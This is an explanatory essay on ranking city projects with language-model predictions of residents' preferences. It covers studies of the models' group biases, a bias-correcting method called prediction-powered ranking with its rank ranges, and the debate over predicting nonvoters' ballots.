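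A city could tell neighbouring projects in the ranking apart using human answers alone, but it would need many of them. Near the middle of the list, doing so with 95% confidence takes about 5,500 comparisons for each project, or 90,000 in total if we treat the comparisons as independent. That would be 68 comparisons from each of the 1,330 Aarau residents who voted. A language model can easily make 90,000 predictions, but the extra precision is useful only if the model's bias is well below 1.9 points.

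### Evidence that predictions share errors

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published an experiment on whether AI-generated surveys can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith adds that the simulated respondents' answers tended to overstate differences between demographic groups and that some looked almost unanimous.

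Predicting near-unanimous answers does little harm when a city is choosing between two options, because the majority stays the same. It can distort a ranking of many options more. For example, if a model predicts 95% support for a project that 60% of people support, but correctly predicts 80% support for another, it ranks the less popular project higher.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured such group errors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predict the votes of 10,912 people in the American National Election Studies for 2012, 2016 and 2020. The personas gave each person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not their party. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and their totals were off by only 3.1 points (Claude) and 1.4 points (Llama).

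The errors were much larger within groups. The table shows how many percentage points Claude's predicted Democratic share was above or below the real one.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| People with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

In 2016, the errors for men and women almost cancelled, and Claude's total was off by about 0.1 points. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the predictions were nearly perfect. For 2020, we can calculate from the published figures that the real gap between women and men was about 5.5 points, while Claude predicted about 20.

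These errors came from a gender stereotype. When the persona contained only a person's gender, Claude assigned men to one candidate and women to the other in all 20 repetitions. The fuller persona weakened this effect but did not remove it.

Repeating the questions didn't help. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and the largest racial-group errors did not differ significantly between one run and five. Averaging the runs instead of taking the most common answer changed group errors by at most 1.5 points.

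Leaving details out of the persona sometimes helped. Removing gender reduced Claude's largest error for a gender group in 2020 from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and removing education reduced its largest error for an education group from 10.9 to 3.9. Individual accuracy hardly changed in either case. But when Qi and colleagues left out race, Claude's predicted Democratic share for Black voters went from within 1 point of the real figure to 18.5 points too low. A city can't assume that adding or removing a detail makes predictions fairer without checking them against real answers.

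Instructions to be fair made some errors worse. When a prompt asked the model to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That group had only 89 people, so its figures are uncertain, and errors for racial groups varied between elections. The errors for men and less-educated voters went in the same direction in all three elections and with both models.

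All of these votes had two options, so the errors had to cancel in only one total. A ranking of 33 projects depends on 528 pairwise totals. If a model exaggerates how much men like sports projects and how much women like cultural ones, the two errors may cancel for some pairs but not others.

Opinions on city projects may also be harder to predict than votes in presidential elections. Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated answers with real polls in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They did the study for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people and so has an interest in the result. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points of one on party preference for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. An error of that size would move one of our 33 evenly spaced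 projects six places.

Agreement between repeated simulations would not reveal such a problem. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini with three samples of real people. The simulated samples could match their own earlier results very closely without matching people's answers as closely.

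### A simulated referendum on 27 proposals

Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate referendums on public transport in Chicago and Houston without collecting any human ballots. Each proposal set a fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers at one of three levels (low, medium or high), which made 27 proposals.

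The simulated voters represented communities rather than individual residents. In one version, the model relied on its training data for information about each community. In another, the prompt added local figures on incomes, household spending and use of public transport. In a third, the model voted as an average resident of the city. The models either approved exactly five proposals, approved any number, or ranked up to five.

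Yan and colleagues used instant-runoff voting to combine preferences. This rule eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot, and repeats until one option has a majority. In our example with 11 residents, the garden is eliminated first, its two ballots go to the cinema, and the cinema beats the pumps 7 to 4.

The winning policies were broadly similar to those a conventional travel model recommended, though the simulated voters disliked taxes more. The leading policies stayed the same across ballot formats. In Houston, GPT-4o favoured lower taxes and higher driver fees than in Chicago, which Yan and colleagues take as a hint that it was responding to local politics.

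Without human ballots, we can't tell whether the predicted dislike of taxes is a strength or a fault. The travel model estimates which policy would benefit travellers, and real voters might well dislike taxes more than its estimates imply. But the language models might also have exaggerated that dislike, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

The agreement with the travel model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts included that model's estimates of each policy's effects. A language model that relied on those estimates would tend to agree with the benchmark even if its training data contained nothing about Chicago. And using one voter for a whole community removes disagreement within it, since a community split 55 to 45 casts the same ballot as a unanimous one.

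The simulation could still help identify proposals worth discussing or check whether the choice of voting rule matters. Testing its accuracy would require residents of Chicago or Houston to vote on the same 27 proposals.

### Correcting predictions with human answers

If a city can collect some human answers, it can estimate the model's bias and subtract it. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, developed a method for doing this with pairwise comparisons. They wanted to rank language models by how often people prefer their answers, but the calculation would work the same way for policy proposals:

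1. Ask a random sample of residents to compare random pairs of proposals.
2. Have the model predict those same answers, as well as many more that nobody has given.
3. Calculate how far the model's win rate for each proposal differs from the residents' win rate on the comparisons that both made.
4. Use that difference to correct the model's win rate on the larger set.
5. Work out which differences between proposals are too large to be chance, and report a range of possible ranks for each proposal.

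In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected win rate = model's rate on the large set + (residents' rate − model's rate on the shared set)

Suppose the model gives the cinema a win rate of 60% on the large set. On the shared comparisons, the model gives it 62% but residents give it 55%. The corrected win rate is 60 + (55 − 62) = 53%.

When the model predicts individual answers poorly, this correction can be noisier than using the human answers alone. Chatzi and colleagues therefore multiply both of the model's rates by a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves only the human answers, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. Because the model's rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, the model's bias cancels on average for any weight.

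We can estimate how much a city would gain from this in an idealised case where each proposal wins half its comparisons, the answers are independent and the model makes a very large number of predictions. The best weight is then 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the pairwise accuracy, and the correction multiplies the effective number of human answers by 1/(1 − (2*p* − 1)²).

| Pairwise accuracy | Best weight | What 500 human answers are worth |
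|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | About 520 |
| 76.7% | 0.53 | About 700 |
| 85% | 0.70 | About 980 |
| 95% | 0.90 | About 2,600 |

With predictions as accurate as those of the best fine-tuned model in Brazil, 500 answers would give about the same precision as 700 answers without predictions. This gain is useful but modest, and more predictions would not increase it. The Brazilian experiment reported a much larger gain from adding predictions to a 5% sample, but its method did not subtract the model's bias, so it could reduce noise further but left an error of unknown size.

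### Ranges instead of exact ranks

A proposal's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of proposals clearly ahead of it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of proposals minus the number clearly behind it. Chatzi and colleagues call the range from best to worst a rank-set.

Suppose five proposals have the corrected win rates below and, to keep the example simple, only differences of more than 8 points are clear.

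| Proposal | Corrected win rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 66% | 1–2 |
| Playground | 61% | 1–2 |
| Pumps | 50% | 3–4 |
| Boules court | 44% | 3–4 |
| Garden | 29% | 5 |

The full method estimates the uncertainty of all the win rates together, so the threshold can differ from pair to pair. As the number of human comparisons grows, the chance that every range contains its proposal's true rank approaches a value at or above the level the tester chose, such as 95%. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model makes the ranges wider.

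A city can use the ranges to decide which projects it needs to ask more people about. With our 33 evenly spaced projects and the same 8-point threshold, most projects have a range of nine ranks. If the budget covers 17 projects of similar cost, the top 13 are certain to be funded and the bottom 12 are certain to miss out, so the city needs more human votes only on the eight in between.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method with human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. They used GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 as automated judges. Ranges based partly on human comparisons were more likely to contain the true ranks than ranges based on an automated judge alone.

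If the method were applied to policies, each resident would probably answer many questions. The calculation would have to allow for this, because 500 answers from 20 people contain less information about a city than 500 answers from 500 people. The method also ranks options by average win rate, which is the Borda count, so it gives no guarantee for a city that uses Kemeny's rule or Aarau's equal shares.

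The human sample has to be random too. If only politically active residents answer, the correction removes the model's errors about active residents but may leave its errors about everyone else. In cheap online surveys, some of the answers may also come from software. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone who runs five AI accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, earning $30,000 a month. Pew recruits its own panel members, who each have one account and take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so the same fraud would earn about $22.

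### The dispute over using predicted preferences

Supporters of using predictions say that asking everyone is expensive and that many people don't answer. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Gudiño and colleagues used predictions to extend a small sample, and Majumdar and colleagues used them to restore the ballots of likely abstainers. YouGov (2026), a polling company with its own digital twins, argues that what matters is a rich, current and verifiable body of information about real people.

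On the other side, Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion and reports only what real people tell it. One reason for this position is that a prediction depends on patterns in earlier data, so it may miss a change of mind that a survey can detect. If a flood makes residents care about drainage, a survey taken the next week can detect the change, but a model working from last year's personas may not.

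Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* cites a warning from Weatherby and Recht that invented answers can influence public opinion instead of reporting it. A city that published a predicted ranking before a vote might discourage supporters of the projects near the bottom, and the prediction would then look more accurate than it was.

Supporters can reply that surveys of people make errors too. The 2026 US Senate elections allow a direct comparison on results that nobody knew in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data for 14 races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. The difference is fairly small for 14 races, but it could be larger for a local ballot,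 because a language model's training data covers local politics less.

The disagreement is sharper over abstainers. Only about 9% of Aarau's eligible voters took part, so supporters of prediction can fairly argue that counting only the ballots cast gives a biased picture of what the city wants. Opponents can answer that some people abstain on purpose, perhaps because they are happy to leave the decision to others, and that nobody has authorised a model to vote for them. Abstainers also have no ballot to compare with the prediction, so they may never learn that it was wrong.

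There is also a practical objection, because predicted ballots for all of Aarau's roughly 12,980 eligible nonvoters would outnumber the real ones by almost ten to one. A 5-point bias in the predicted ballots would shift the total by about 4.5 points. In the United States, people with less education are less likely to vote, and they are one of the groups for which Qi and colleagues found a consistent bias. Errors that cancel across the whole electorate may therefore not cancel among nonvoters.

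Whether these objections are decisive depends on how the city uses the ranking. If it is a forecast that helps officials choose which projects to discuss at a public meeting, errors are easy to correct because residents can object there. But if the ranking is a binding count, an error determines how the city spends its money.

A 2025 paper from Northeastern University, quoted by Futurism, recommends using AI to improve research design while keeping human samples as the standard. Prediction-powered ranking meets that condition because human answers determine the correction. The city could also use it for abstainers, but would first have to persuade a random sample of them to answer. A few hundred respondents might be enough to measure the model's bias, but not to rank all 33 projects exactly.
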